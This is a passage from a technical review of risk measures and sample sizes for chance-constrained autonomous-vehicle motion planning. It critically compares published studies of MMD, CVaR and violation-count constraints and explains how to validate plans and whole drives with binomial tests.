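All the covering radii so far shrink to zero as N grows, so they can't protect against a wrong generator. Suppose again that the generator assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the true value is 0.6 m. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 8 cm, however many scenarios the planner draws. A ball of that radius contains the true distribution, but guarding against the whole ball at α = 5% requires a gap of 2.6 m, while the true distribution requires only 0.99 m. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.48 m, the MMD between the two distributions is 0.083. The floor ε/√2 is then 5.9%, so if the ball is large enough to cover this modest error, no gap can meet a 5% limit.

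The generator can't reveal its own error, so the engineer has to estimate this part of the radius from real outcomes. By the triangle inequality, a sufficient radius is the sum of three parts:

- the covering radius for the N simulated scenarios,
- the measured distance between the predictor and n recorded outcomes,
- the covering radius for those n outcomes.

Running more simulations reduces only the first. With 100 recorded outcomes, the third is 0.27 for an MMD ball, several times the error it is meant to detect. The recordings must also come from comparable situations, but each situation on the road happens only once.

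Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, derive such a radius for a model of human decisions, for example whether a driver at a crossing brakes or drives on. They measure distance by relative entropy, which suits a short list of possible decisions. It doesn't work for a ball around sampled trajectories, because it is infinite for any distribution that includes an unsampled one. For their example model, the radius after n observed decisions, with confidence 1 − δ, is

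(B·R/√n) · (2 + √(2 ln(2/δ))),

where B limits the size of the model's inputs and R that of its parameters. With B = R = 1 and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.47 for 100 observations and 0.047 for 10,000. If the model gives a dangerous decision a probability of 5%, the planner has to allow for 37% in the first case and 13% in the second. Even that is too low for some situations, because the radius limits the error averaged over all traffic situations and a rare one may be worse. The derivation also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the drivers correctly. If none does, the radius can be too small for any n.

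Other planners assume a value for the radius. *U-OBCA* (2026), a planner for vehicles in narrow spaces, assumes a known upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution and a normal one. *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control* (2021) places a Wasserstein ball around a learned obstacle predictor to account for its errors. How well such methods protect against a wrong distribution depends on how accurate the assumed radius is.

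In *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information*, Rahaman, Kumari and Hota (2025) trained a predictor on a simulated car that tries to avoid collisions, then tested their planner against cars that ignored or provoked it. Their table gives a discrepancy of about 0.0005 between two sets of cooperative trajectories, 0.62 between cooperative and indifferent ones, and 1.67 between cooperative and adversarial ones. MMD can't exceed 1.41 with their kernel, so these must be squared values, and the distances are 0.02, 0.79 and 1.29. A ball large enough to include the adversarial car's distribution would have a worst-case collision probability of at least 91% for almost any plan.

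Their planner nevertheless kept farther from the other car as the radius grew, over 25 runs per scenario. It used the practical constraint of Nemmour and colleagues with eight training samples, chosen because they fitted the data well. At each time step, that constraint is never stricter than staying clear of the eight sampled positions, whatever the radius. The extra distance is therefore useful caution, but the ball can't have covered the change in behaviour. They report minimum distances but no violation rates, and even 25 runs without a collision would only rule out risks above 11%.

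## What the published comparisons show

Two research groups have tested these risk measures against one another. Sharma and Singh found in two studies that plans chosen with MMD collide less often than plans chosen with CVaR, and one of the studies also found fewer collisions with MMD than with the violation fraction. The advantage was largest when the planner checked only a few scenarios. Brudermüller and colleagues compared three limits on the number of sampled collisions. Many of the differences are too large to be due to chance, but their cause is less clear because every plan in the main MMD comparisons had an estimated risk of zero.

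### Three driving benchmarks

In *MMD-OPT*, Sharma and Singh ran the same optimiser with three risk measures: MMD, the violation fraction and the CVaR of the residuals. With MMD, the planner drew 100 scenarios per obstacle and checked a subset of N′. With the other two, it drew N′ scenarios and checked them all. They measured the collision rate of each finished plan on at least a hundred times as many validation scenarios as the planner had used. They present the results as box plots, and their text gives ratios instead of rates.

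The simplest benchmark had 100 random layouts, each with three stationary obstacles in uncertain positions. The position noise had one, two or three peaks. With one peak and five scenarios, the collision rate in the worst layout was half as high with MMD as with the violation fraction. With two peaks, the worst-layout rate with MMD was about a fifth of the rate with either the violation fraction or CVaR. Collision rates fell fastest with MMD as N′ grew.

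The next benchmark had one moving obstacle with two possible intentions, such as keeping its lane or changing it. With five scenarios, MMD had a third of the median collision rate of the alternatives. In one setting, the MMD plans had no collisions on the validation scenarios.

The most realistic benchmark used 160 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, with predictions from Trajectron++. The median collision rate was zero for all three measures, so the measures differed only in the harder scenes. When the car could change lanes and the planner checked 25 scenarios, the collision rate in the worst scene was about half as high with MMD. Sharma and Singh found a similar pattern with a vehicle model that included tyre forces and sideslip.

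The worst result among 100 layouts varies by chance. Suppose a planner in the running example takes the smallest gap that avoids five random scenarios, and repeats this 100 times. The highest true risk among the 100 gaps is typically 63%, but it falls outside 51% to 78% in one such benchmark in ten. Chance alone would therefore rarely make two of these benchmarks differ by a factor of two, and could not realistically make them differ by a factor of five. For 25 scenarios and 160 repetitions the range is 15% to 28%, so the twofold difference on nuScenes is weaker evidence.

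In one nuScenes scene, at an intersection without signals, the predictor included both left and right turns for a crossing car, which turned left in the recording. The MMD plan stayed closest to the human driver's path, while the other two plans also kept clear of the right turn. Sharma and Singh attribute this to the reduced set capturing the more likely manoeuvre, and they call the other plans overly conservative. But a plan with zero estimated risk must avoid every scenario in its set, however small the scenario's weight, unless negative weights cancel. The MMD plan could therefore ignore the right turn only if the reduced set contained few such trajectories or none. If the car had turned right, the other two plans would probably have been safer.

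### The ablations and the scenario baseline

Sharma and Singh also replaced the optimised reduced set of five scenarios with five randomly selected ones, keeping MMD as the risk measure. The median and worst collision rates both rose, most clearly for distributions far from normal.

In the reverse experiment, Sharma and Singh used the reduced set with the violation fraction and CVaR on the nuScenes scenes. The collision rates hardly changed, and they conclude that reduced sets benefit only MMD. But if a better choice of scenarios explained MMD's lead on nuScenes, the other measures should have caught up with the same scenarios. The experiment may have been insensitive, because the median collision rate was zero for every measure and only a few scenes could show an improvement.

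The moving-obstacle experiment also compared MMD with the scenario approach, using as many scenarios as the reduced set contained. Plans from the scenario approach collided much more often. This baseline also requires zero sampled collisions, so a laxer safety condition can't explain the difference. However, it ran on a different solver, CasADi. An exact solver moves the plan right up to the sampled obstacles if that lowers the objective value, whereas a search that tries a finite number of proposals often stops short of them. The difference in solvers may therefore account for part of the gap.

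### Random vehicle dynamics

Sharma and Singh (2025) tested MMD on a car with random errors in its own motion. The planner simulates N² runs and checks N of them. They also tested a simpler variant that simulates N runs and checks all of them with equal weights. The CVaR planner does the same, so these two planners use the same number of simulations and checks.

The stationary benchmark had 200 random layouts with three obstacles, and the other had one moving obstacle. Both used normal noise and skewed beta-distributed noise, at two strengths. The table gives the median and worst collision rates for selected settings.

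| Obstacles and noise | N | CVaR, median / worst | MMD without reduced set | MMD with reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, weaker normal | 2 | 4% / 32.5% | 1.8% / 22.9% | 1.8% / 23.4% |
| Stationary, weaker normal | 4 | 1.25% / 16.4% | 0.7% / 7.5% | 0.85% / 9.5% |
| Stationary, weaker normal | 6 | 1.35% / 10.4% | 0.6% / 8.4% | 0.2% / 4% |
| Stationary, weaker beta | 6 | 0% / 3% | 0% / 1.5% | 0% / 1.5% |
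| Stationary, stronger beta | 6 | 0.25% / 6% | 0% / 2.3% | 0% / 1.5% |
| Moving, stronger normal | 2 | 9% / 46.3% | 6.7% / 40.7% | 7.8% / 49.2% |
| Moving, stronger normal | 6 | 1.6% / 11.3% | 1.4% / 10.4% | 1.35% / 11.4% |
| Moving, stronger beta | 2 | 17.3% / 80.4% | 13% / 78.9% | 5.1% / 35.2% |
| Moving, stronger beta | 4 | 5.6% / 36.3% | 5.85% / 39.5% | 0.65% / 12.9% |
| Moving, stronger beta | 6 | 3.5% / 22.2% | 2.4% / 18.4% | 1.4% / 15.2% |

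Sharma and Singh write that the MMD methods consistently outperform CVaR, and nearly all their results support this. Across the 24 combinations of obstacles, noise and N, the full method had a lower median than CVaR in 22 and the same median in the other two. Its worst rate was lower in 22 and higher in two. The variant without a reduced set had a lower median in 21 and a lower worst rate in 23. The differences are too consistent for chance to explain.

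The size of the advantage varies a lot. With a moving obstacle and stronger normal noise, the three methods are nearly equal at N = 6, and the full method has the highest worst rate at N = 2. With stationary obstacles and weaker beta noise, all three medians are zero from N = 4. Sharma and Singh describe the worst rate at N = 6 with stronger beta noise as half that of CVaR, but their table lists 1.5% against 6%, which is a quarter.

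The reduced set helped mainly with the moving obstacle, where it lowered the median in 11 of 12 settings. With stationary obstacles it lowered the median in two settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in six. Results for individual settings are also noisy. With the moving obstacle and stronger beta noise, the full method's median rose from 0.65% to 1.4% when N grew from 4 to 6, although more scenarios should have helped.

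### Repeated planning in the CARLA simulator

Sharma and Singh then let the car replan continuously in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten obstacles on the Town 5 map and eight on Town 10. Each run took about 2,000 planning steps, and the planner checked two scenarios per candidate plan at each step. They report 50 runs per town.

| Noise | Town | CVaR | MMD without reduced set | MMD with reduced set |
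|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, normal | 5 | 7.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Lower, beta | 5 | 0% | 2.63% | 0% |
| Lower, normal | 10 | 16.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Lower, beta | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Higher, normal | 5 | 15% | 3.28% | 0% |
| Higher, beta | 5 | 45% | 3.33% | 0% |
| Higher, normal | 10 | 17% | 2.44% | 4% |
| Higher, beta | 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

A planner that ignored the noise collided in every run at the lower noise level.

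Many of these percentages don't fit the stated number of runs. With 50 runs, every collision rate must be a multiple of 2%. But 7.69% is 1 in 13, 16.67% is 1 in 6 and 2.63% is 1 in 38, and 3.28% requires at least 61 runs. The number of runs probably differed between conditions.

One collision in 13 runs against none in 13 is no evidence that one planner is safer. The 45% rate is evidence of a difference, even if it came from only 20 runs with nine collisions, the smallest number of runs that gives exactly 45%. If two equally safe planners made 20 runs each and had nine collisions between them, all nine would belong to one particular planner less than once in a thousand comparisons.

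The MMD planner's average speed was 8–32% higher than the CVaR planner's in all eight conditions, so slow driving doesn't explain its safety. It also violated the lane limits more in all eight. Sharma and Singh attribute the CVaR planner's lower lane violations to collisions that cut its runs short, but this can't explain the difference under the lower beta noise, where neither planner collided. In Town 10 under that noise, lane violation was 0.99% for the MMD planner and 0.55% for the CVaR planner. The MMD planner may have made room for itself by leaving its lane.

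### A corrected count, a plain count and a stricter count

Brudermüller and colleagues tested CC-VPSTO with repeated planning in three simulated environments, each with four or five randomly moving obstacles. The robot used 100 scenarios per plan and planned five seconds ahead. They ran 1,000 trials per environment at each of five risk limits from 5% to 80%. At the 5% limit no trial ended in a collision, which supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the probability of collision per trial in each environment. Higher risk limits gave faster motions and more collisions.

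The executed motion was much safer than the limit set for each plan. Brudermüller and colleagues explain that each plan must be safe for its whole duration, but the robot carries out only the first part before it replans. A planner that avoided only the average of the sampled obstacle paths was fastest, but about as unsafe as CC-VPSTO with an 80% limit. In the hardest environment, both collided in half of the runs.

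They then varied the number of scenarios and compared three limits, with a risk limit of 20% and 1,000 runs per environment at each sample size. The corrected count used a confidence of 99%. The plain count allowed collisions in 20% of the scenarios. The third, which they call CVaR, is the CVaR of a collision indicator rather than of a distance. By their own derivation, keeping it below 0.6 means limiting the collision probability to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. All three are therefore limits on the same count, and they differ only in how many collisions they permit:

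| Scenarios | Corrected count | Plain count | "CVaR" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 50 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 170 | 200 | 120 |

Brudermüller and colleagues report that only the corrected count combined a high success rate with few collisions at small sample sizes. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 100 planning steps without a collision. As the number of scenarios grew, the corrected and plain counts converged, and the success rate under the third limit fell. Brudermüller and colleagues plot the rates as curves and don't compare motion durations under the three limits.

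The thresholds explain this pattern. With few scenarios, the corrected count is the strictest of the three, and it relaxes towards the plain count as N grows. At about 150 scenarios it permits as many collisions as the 12% limit, and beyond that it permits more. The 12% limit does not change with N, so with many scenarios it rejects every plan with a risk between 12% and 20%. As a result, the robot probably fails to reach its goal in time more often.

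The set-up is not entirely clear. Brudermüller and colleagues say they used 95% confidence in all experiments and that the results for 100 scenarios match the earlier test. But at 95%, the corrected count would permit 13 collisions instead of 10, which is looser than the 12% limit rather than stricter.

The experiment supports correcting a violation count for the sample size, but it provides no evidence about a CVaR computed from distances, such as the one Lew and colleagues use.

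Brudermüller and colleagues also tested several risk limits on a real robot arm that had to cross a conveyor belt without touching a moving box. With 70 runs per limit, the arm collided less often at a 20% limit than at the stricter 10% limit. They attribute this reversal to the variance of the results, so 70 runs can be too few to rank even quite different settings.

### What zero estimated risk leaves to compare

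Sharma and Singh ensured that every plan reached zero estimated risk so that the optimiser would not influence the comparison. They attribute the remaining differences in collision rate to the estimation error of each risk measure. But when the three measures are computed on the same equally weighted scenarios, they are zero for exactly the same plans, so estimation error can't explain why one finished plan is safer than another.

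The two remaining possible causes are the scenarios each planner checked and the plan its search returned. This is an inference from the design of the studies, since neither measured the two effects separately.

In Sharma and Singh's second study, the variant without a reduced set comes closest to separating the effect of selecting scenarios from the effect of the search. It used as many simulations and collision checks as the CVaR planner and weighted every run equally, yet had a lower median collision rate in 21 of 24 settings. Since this variant didn't select scenarios, the search must have caused the improvement.

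The search could cause such a difference because early candidates still collide in some scenarios, and the risk measure determines which of them the optimiser builds on. Suppose one candidate collides in one of six scenarios and another collides in all six, always to the same depth. If the tail share α is at most one sixth, the CVaR is the largest residual, so it is the same for both candidates. MMD is six times larger for the second. An optimiser using MMD therefore moves its next proposals towards the first candidate, and it may end up further from the obstacles before the score reaches zero and stops guiding the search.

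Sharma and Singh's explanation is that CVaR needs more samples for a stable estimate, while kernel embeddings capture more of the distribution from a few. This fits the example, since MMD uses all six residuals and the CVaR only one. But it explains why MMD guides the search better, not why it would score the finished plan more accurately. A better guide helps a planner but does not reduce the number of scenarios needed for a safety guarantee.

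The collision rates suggest that the search matters a great deal. In the gap example, the smallest gap that avoids two random scenarios has a median risk of 29%, which falls to 11% with six scenarios. In the first rows of the table for random dynamics, the CVaR planner's medians were 4% and 1.35%. The sampled scenarios alone would not force a plan to be that safe. In most layouts, the plan must have kept its distance for other reasons, such as a free lane.

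A planner can also keep its distance by accepting a longer or less comfortable route. Neither study reports the task cost of the plans in the single-plan benchmarks, so some of the safety may have come from accepting such routes. In both studies the optimiser adds the risk score to its other cost terms. The squared MMD can never exceed 2 under their kernel, while the CVaR has the scale of the residuals, so the same weight would give the two measures different amounts of influence on the plan. Sharma and Singh don't report whether they adjusted the weights for each measure.

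### The tail share and the bandwidth

Neither MMD study states the tail share α of its CVaR baseline or explains how Sharma and Singh chose it. The value makes no difference when the estimated risk is zero, but it can change the search. In the example with six scenarios, a tail share of 100% would make the CVaR equal to the average residual, and the candidate with one collision would then be rated one sixth as risky as the candidate with six. A larger tail share might therefore have given the CVaR planner much of the guidance that MMD provides.

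The search for the reduced set chooses the kernel bandwidth separately for each obstacle in *MMD-OPT* and for each candidate plan in the second study. The search doesn't use the validation results, so the bandwidth was not tuned to the benchmark. But the bandwidth does adapt to every scene, which the CVaR planner's tail share apparently did not. Sharma and Singh don't explain how they set the bandwidth for the variant without a reduced set.

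### A test that would isolate estimation error

To find out which measure estimates risk best, an experimenter has to take the optimiser out of the comparison and bring it back afterwards.

1. **Fix the plans before drawing scenarios.** The plans should cover true risks from about 0.5% to 20% in several traffic situations. With a million fresh scenarios per plan, the standard error of a 5% risk is only 0.02 percentage points.
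2. **Use the same scenarios for every measure.** Each repetition draws one set, and all three measures are functions of the same constraint values. To test reduced sets, the experimenter draws 100 scenarios and compares a selected subset, a random subset of the same size and the full 100.
3. **Put the measures on a common scale.** A probability, a distance in metres and an MMD have no common unit. The experimenter can instead set each threshold so that a plan with a risk of exactly 5% passes in 5% of draws, and then compare how often safer plans pass.
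4. **Let each measure guide the same optimiser.** The planners should have equal numbers of draws and checks and equal computing time. By varying the weight on risk, the experimenter gets a curve of true collision rate against task cost for each measure, and can compare the measures at equal cost. The tail share and the bandwidth should be tuned with equal effort on separate layouts.

The third step can be worked out for two measures in the running example. With 100 scenarios and a threshold that lets a 0.82 m gap pass in 5% of draws, a count of collisions accepts a 1 m gap 38% of the time, with borderline counts decided at random. The CVaR of the constraint values accepts the same gap about half the time because it also uses the near misses. This advantage depends on the normal distribution. For other distributions, the same CVaR threshold can have a very different failure rate, while the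 count threshold holds for all of them. The test therefore has to include several distributions and check each threshold on distributions it was not set for.

The published results cover only part of the fourth step. Sharma and Singh tested MMD with selected and random subsets. They tested CVaR and the violation fraction with random scenarios and, on nuScenes, with the selected subset, but not with all 100 scenarios. Based on their timings, a CVaR planner could probably have checked 50 random scenarios in less time than the MMD planner needed to select and check five. In the gap example, the smallest gap that avoids a collision in all 50 random scenarios has an average risk of 2%, compared with 10% for five representative scenarios.

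## Choosing a risk measure and a sample size, and testing the plan

An engineer who sets up a sampled risk constraint can work in this order:

1. State the tolerated collision probability α, the failure probability δ and the period that α covers, such as one plan or a whole drive.
2. Decide whether a deep collision should count for more than a shallow one.
3. Choose the risk measure that will guide the optimiser.
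4. Reserve computing time for validation and spend the rest on planning scenarios.
5. Let the planner search for a plan.
6. Test the plan on validation scenarios, with the number of permitted collisions fixed beforehand.
7. Decide in advance what the vehicle does if the plan fails.

For the car passing an obstacle, the engineer might allow a 5% risk over one five-second plan at 95% confidence, treat all contacts alike, and have the car brake behind the obstacle if its plan fails.

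### Choosing the measure

A scraped mirror and a crushed door count equally toward a collision probability. CVaR is an alternative when collision depth matters, but a guarantee on it requires a known maximum depth. The engineer can also keep counting collisions and add a stricter limit for deep ones. Suppose the probability limits are 5% for any collision and 0.5% for an overlap of more than 30 cm. If a δ of 5% is split equally between the two tests, the second needs 736 scenarios without a deep overlap.

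| Measure | What it controls | What governs the sample need | Main assumptions | Sign that N is too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected collision count | Collision probability | α, and how far the plan's risk lies below it | Independent scenarios that did not shape the plan | No permitted count exists, or the test rejects almost every plan |
| CVaR of the constraint values | Average of the worst α share; if it is at most zero, the collision probability is at most α | αN, the number of scenarios in the tail, and how heavy the tail is | Finite variance in the tail; a known maximum for a guarantee | αN ≤ 1, so the estimate is the largest sample |
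| MMD of the residuals | A mixture of collision probability and depth | The number of sampled collisions | A suitable kernel and bandwidth | The score is zero for plans that collide on fresh scenarios |
| Robust constraint | Collision probability for every distribution within a radius | The radius compared with α | The true distribution lies within the radius | The worst-case risk exceeds α for every plan |

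An engineer can use one risk measure to search for a plan and another to certify it. The search might use MMD because only a few scenarios fit into the planning cycle, or CVaR because the solver needs gradients. The final test can still count violations, since that only requires checking whether one occurs in each validation scenario.

Redrawing the scenarios and planning again is a useful check for any measure. If the plan changes a lot, N is too small. In the gap example with one permitted collision in 100 scenarios, the chosen gap has a standard deviation of about 15 cm across draws. With 1,000 scenarios and the corrected threshold, it is about 4 cm. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) shows the effect in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. When the planner used sampled estimates of the collision probability, every run produced a different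 path, and in four runs it reached a point where it had no admissible plan. With another estimation method, the paths were smooth and the planner always had a plan.

### Validation tests that permit collisions

The smallest test for a 5% limit at 95% confidence uses 59 validation scenarios and permits no collisions, so it rejects many good plans. Larger tests can permit a few collisions at the same confidence. For each permitted number of collisions, the table gives the smallest number of scenarios, how often plans with three different true risks pass, and the gap the car needs for its plan to pass the test nine times out of ten.

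| Permitted collisions | Scenarios | Passes at 1% risk | Passes at 2% risk | Passes at 4% risk | Gap that passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 9% | 1.46 m |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 11% | 1.26 m |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 12% | 1.18 m |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% | 14% | 1.14 m |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% | 15% | 1.11 m |

A plan with a risk of 5% or more passes each test at most 5% of the time, so the tests protect equally well against unsafe plans. Larger tests pass safe plans more often. Increasing the number of scenarios from 59 to 181 more than doubles the passing rate at 2% risk and lets the car pass 35 cm closer. The gain per added scenario shrinks as the test grows, and a plan with a 4% risk is still unlikely to pass any of these tests.

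Nuclear engineers face the same choice when they use repeated simulations to show that a quantity such as a temperature stays within a limit. Their method, Wilks' formula, takes the largest result of 59 runs, or the fourth largest of 153, as an upper limit on the 95th percentile. Using the fourth largest is the same as allowing three violations. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the formula on a normal distribution at Idaho National Laboratory. The largest of 59 values overestimated the true 95th percentile by 41% on average, and the fourth largest of 153 by 21%. They recommended 153 runs for the laboratory's future safety analyses, accepting the remaining overestimate because the more precise alternative took 1,200 runs. For the car, the two rules give average gaps of 1.16 m and 0.99 m, compared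 with the 0.82 m it would need if the engineer knew the distribution.

### Dividing the time between planning and validation

A planning scenario takes more computing time than a validation scenario because the planner must check every candidate against it. Suppose drawing a scenario takes 0.1 ms, one check takes 1 µs and the search compares 1,000 candidates. A planning scenario then takes 1.1 ms and a validation scenario about 0.1 ms. In a 100 ms cycle, a planner that reserves 181 scenarios for validation has time for 74 planning scenarios. If it reserves 59, it has time for 85.

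The larger validation test is the better choice here. If the car takes the smallest gap that avoids a collision in all 74 planning scenarios, it passes the test with 181 scenarios 82% of the time. With 85 planning scenarios and the zero-collision test, it passes only 59% of the time. The eleven extra planning scenarios make the plan slightly safer, but not enough to offset the stricter test.

Theory also suggests that testing a plan takes fewer samples than searching for the best one. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, derive sample sizes for estimating risk measures such as CVaR on the total cost of a sequence of decisions. Their upper bound on the samples needed to find the best decision rule is their bound for evaluating a given rule multiplied by the number of decision stages, so it is 20 times as large for a 20-step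 plan.

The time per cycle also depends on the simulator. In tests with a robot arm, Brudermüller and colleagues ran 100 scenarios three times a second on an ordinary desktop processor. Simulating the obstacle's movement took the most time, and they expect a speed-up from parallel computation.

A robot that plans repeatedly can learn from earlier cycles how many planning scenarios it needs. Berger and Jungers do this by fitting a distribution to the measured risks of earlier plans. They reject the rule of using more scenarios after a cycle that exceeded the risk limit and fewer after one that met it, because it would exceed the limit too often. They tested their method on planning a path between two obstacles, a problem with 200 decision variables. The method met its target of a risk of at most 10% in 90% of cycles, both when the obstacles' distribution was fixed and when it changed gradually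 and they gave recent cycles more weight. It missed the target on another test problem, whose number of support scenarios varied strongly between draws, so an engineer should keep checking how often the plans exceed the limit.

### Testing more than one plan

A planner that tests up to 100 candidates has to divide δ among them, as it would for a list of plans. With 100 candidates and a total δ of 5%, the test that permits no collisions needs 149 scenarios instead of 59, and the test that permits four needs 309 instead of 181.

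*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ among the candidate plans. The planner ranks the candidates from most to least cautious, using only the planning scenarios. It then tests them in that order on one validation set, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can accept an unsafe plan only if the first unsafe plan in the ranking passes. That plan is fixed before the planner draws the validation scenarios, so the probability of a false acceptance is at most δ. With twelve candidates, each zero-collision test needs 59 scenarios, compared with 107 if δ is split equally.

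The weakness of fixed-sequence testing is that an unlucky failure early in the ranking prevents the planner from reaching a better plan. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) compared this method with splitting δ for selecting safe behaviour from recorded robot data, with twelve possible thresholds for a safety score. In 2,000 repeated draws on one navigation task, fixed-sequence testing certified a threshold 65% of the time, while an equal split of δ and a refinement of it, Holm's method, each did so 30% of the time.

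Sometimes the engineer doesn't know how many attempts there will be, for example when a team keeps revising its planning software. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) describes a way to divide δ among an unlimited number of attempts, in which attempt k receives the share 6/(π²k²) and the shares add up to 1. For a 5% limit, the zero-collision test needs 69 scenarios for the first attempt, 96 for the second, 158 for the tenth and 248 for the hundredth. Each attempt needs new validation scenarios, but the planner can add those from a failed test to its planning set.

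With this schedule, a test that rejects any plan with a sampled collision may reject plans forever. Suppose every candidate has a true risk of 4%, which is within the 5% limit. The first has about a 6% chance of passing, and later candidates have lower chances because their tests use more samples. Over infinitely many attempts, these chances add up to only about 14%, so the probability that the planner never accepts a plan is at least 86%, although every plan is acceptable. In an example from the same paper, the best possible design has a risk of 7.4% and the limit is 10%. When the required confidence is very high, the probability that a million attempts produce no accepted design is more than 98%.

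Permitting more violations in later attempts solves this problem. If the permitted number grows in proportion to k, the permitted fraction approaches α from below, and the method eventually accepts a plan as long as the planner keeps proposing plans whose risk is clearly below the limit. The paper reports a test of this on a curve-fitting problem with a 1% limit and a δ of one in a million. The first candidate failed a test of 1,432 samples with no violations permitted, and the second passed a test of 2,231 samples with one permitted. Including the 500 samples for the first fit, the method used 4,163 samples, compared with 7,090 for the scenario approach.

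### When no plan passes

A moving vehicle can't test new plans indefinitely, so it needs a fallback that is ready before the test begins. Brudermüller and colleagues always included a candidate plan in which the robot arm stays where it is. An obstacle can still move into a stationary robot, so the planner has to check the fallback against the scenarios as well.

If even the fallback exceeds the limit, the planner still has to choose a course. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) proposes loosening the constraint by the smallest amount that makes a plan possible. The vehicle then follows the least risky course the planner can find, but the engineer can no longer claim that this course meets the original limit and should record each such case.

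Frequent rejections suggest a problem with the planner. If it produces only unsafe plans, every plan that passes is unsafe, however small δ is. *Certified Safety Curation* describes such a case with a simulated four-legged robot, where the method issued a certificate in about 1% of draws and all of those certificates were false. The overall rate of false certificates was still low, as the method guarantees. But repeating the test until a plan passed would have always ended in a false certificate, so the right response would have been to improve the planner.

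### One planning cycle and a whole drive

A 5% risk limit on each plan can still allow a high risk over a whole drive. Suppose a car replans four times a second, each plan covers five seconds, and its 5% risk is spread evenly over that time. The car carries out only the first quarter of a second of each plan, so each cycle has a collision risk of 0.25%. If the risks in different cycles are independent, the probability of a collision during a ten-minute drive of 2,400 cycles is more than 99%.

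Replanning usually makes the drive much safer than this, as in the collision-free trials of CC-VPSTO, because the car sees the obstacle move and changes course. Brudermüller and colleagues suggest discounting risks far in the future, since the robot will have replanned by then. If a plan barely changes between cycles, the scenarios from earlier cycles are also evidence about its safety, although CC-VPSTO's confidence bound doesn't use them.

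However, each replanning cycle may leave the car in a state from which no safe plan exists. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) points out that even a joint limit over the planning horizon doesn't bound the risk of a longer mission.

The simplest way to bound the drive's risk is to divide the tolerated risk equally among its cycles. For a 5% limit on the ten-minute drive, each executed quarter-second may have a risk of about 0.002%. Certifying this takes about 144,000 collision-free scenarios per cycle at 95% confidence, and about 520,000 if the confidence must hold for all 2,400 cycles together. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, criticise this division because it practically forbids any risk on long missions. The division also ignores that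 neighbouring time steps tend to fail together.

Wang and Gros instead require each plan to extend to the end of the mission. Suppose a mission starts with a 95% chance of success. Along the way, bad luck lowers that chance to 80% in some runs, while in others it rises to 99%. If the controller keeps following its original policy, the average remaining chance among runs without a collision never falls below 95%. Requiring 95% again at every step would therefore be too strict and sometimes leave the controller with no admissible policy.

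They show that the controller can replan and still keep a bound for the whole mission. At each step, it compares the new policy with the rest of the old one from the current state and requires

new chance of success ≥ γ × old chance of success,

where γ is at most 1. The chance of success of the whole mission is then at least the initial chance multiplied by all the factors γ. The old policy always satisfies the condition, so the controller never runs out of options.

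This condition is hard to check with samples. If the drive starts with a 96% chance of success and must end with at least 95%, each of 2,399 replans can lower the chance by only about four millionths of its current value. A comparison on a few hundred scenarios can't detect a loss that small. Wang and Gros demonstrate the idea for linear systems and leave horizons shorter than the mission to future work, but a car's planning horizon usually covers only a few seconds of the drive.

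Before the run, *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses sampled disturbance sequences to calculate how far the system may drift from its nominal path, and tightens the constraints by that margin. Each replan continues from the nominal path instead of the measured position, so the rest of the old plan stays available. The resulting limit covers all time steps of the run together and adds no computation during it. The proof applies only to linear systems.

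### Testing the planner on complete drives

For nonlinear vehicles, the engineer can simulate complete drives with the planner switched on. Each scenario is a whole drive, including every replan, and counts as a failure if the car collides at any point. Because the engineer fixes the software before the test, the binomial test applies to the planner as it does to a fixed plan. If at most four of 181 drives end in a collision, the test certifies with 95% confidence that the collision probability per drive is at most 5%. The engineer doesn't need to divide α or δ among the planning cycles, because the test counts failures over whole drives.

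*CORE-RL* (2026) uses this approach to certify controllers trained by reinforcement learning, whose inner workings the tester can't see. It counts failures over a set of episodes and computes the exact binomial bound. The episodes are independent because the simulator starts each one from a new random state. Cutting one long drive into 181 pieces would not give the same guarantee, because neighbouring pieces share traffic and weather.

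*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) builds such a test into the training algorithm. The algorithm trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to keep its accumulated cost within a budget with high probability. It then uses fresh trajectories to estimate the probability that the cost exceeds the budget. If the estimate is not far enough below the allowed limit, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy.

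Their validation needs 2 ln(2m/ζ)/ρ² trajectories per constraint, where m is the number of constraints, ζ is the failure probability and ρ is a safety margin. With confidence 1 − ζ, the algorithm then accepts any policy whose violation probability is at least ρ below the limit and rejects any policy whose violation probability exceeds the limit. For one constraint with a 5% limit, a margin of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 trajectories. The formula comes from a Hoeffding bound, which is loose at low probabilities. An exact binomial test with the same margin and confidence needs only about 1,500 trajectories.

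Simulating complete drives takes a lot of computing. A test with 181 ten-minute drives involves about 434,000 planning cycles. A limit of 0.1% per drive requires at least 2,995 drives without a collision, or about 7.2 million cycles. If each cycle takes a quarter of a second, that is almost three weeks of computing on one machine, though the drives can run in parallel. Changing the planner after a failed test requires new drives and a smaller δ.

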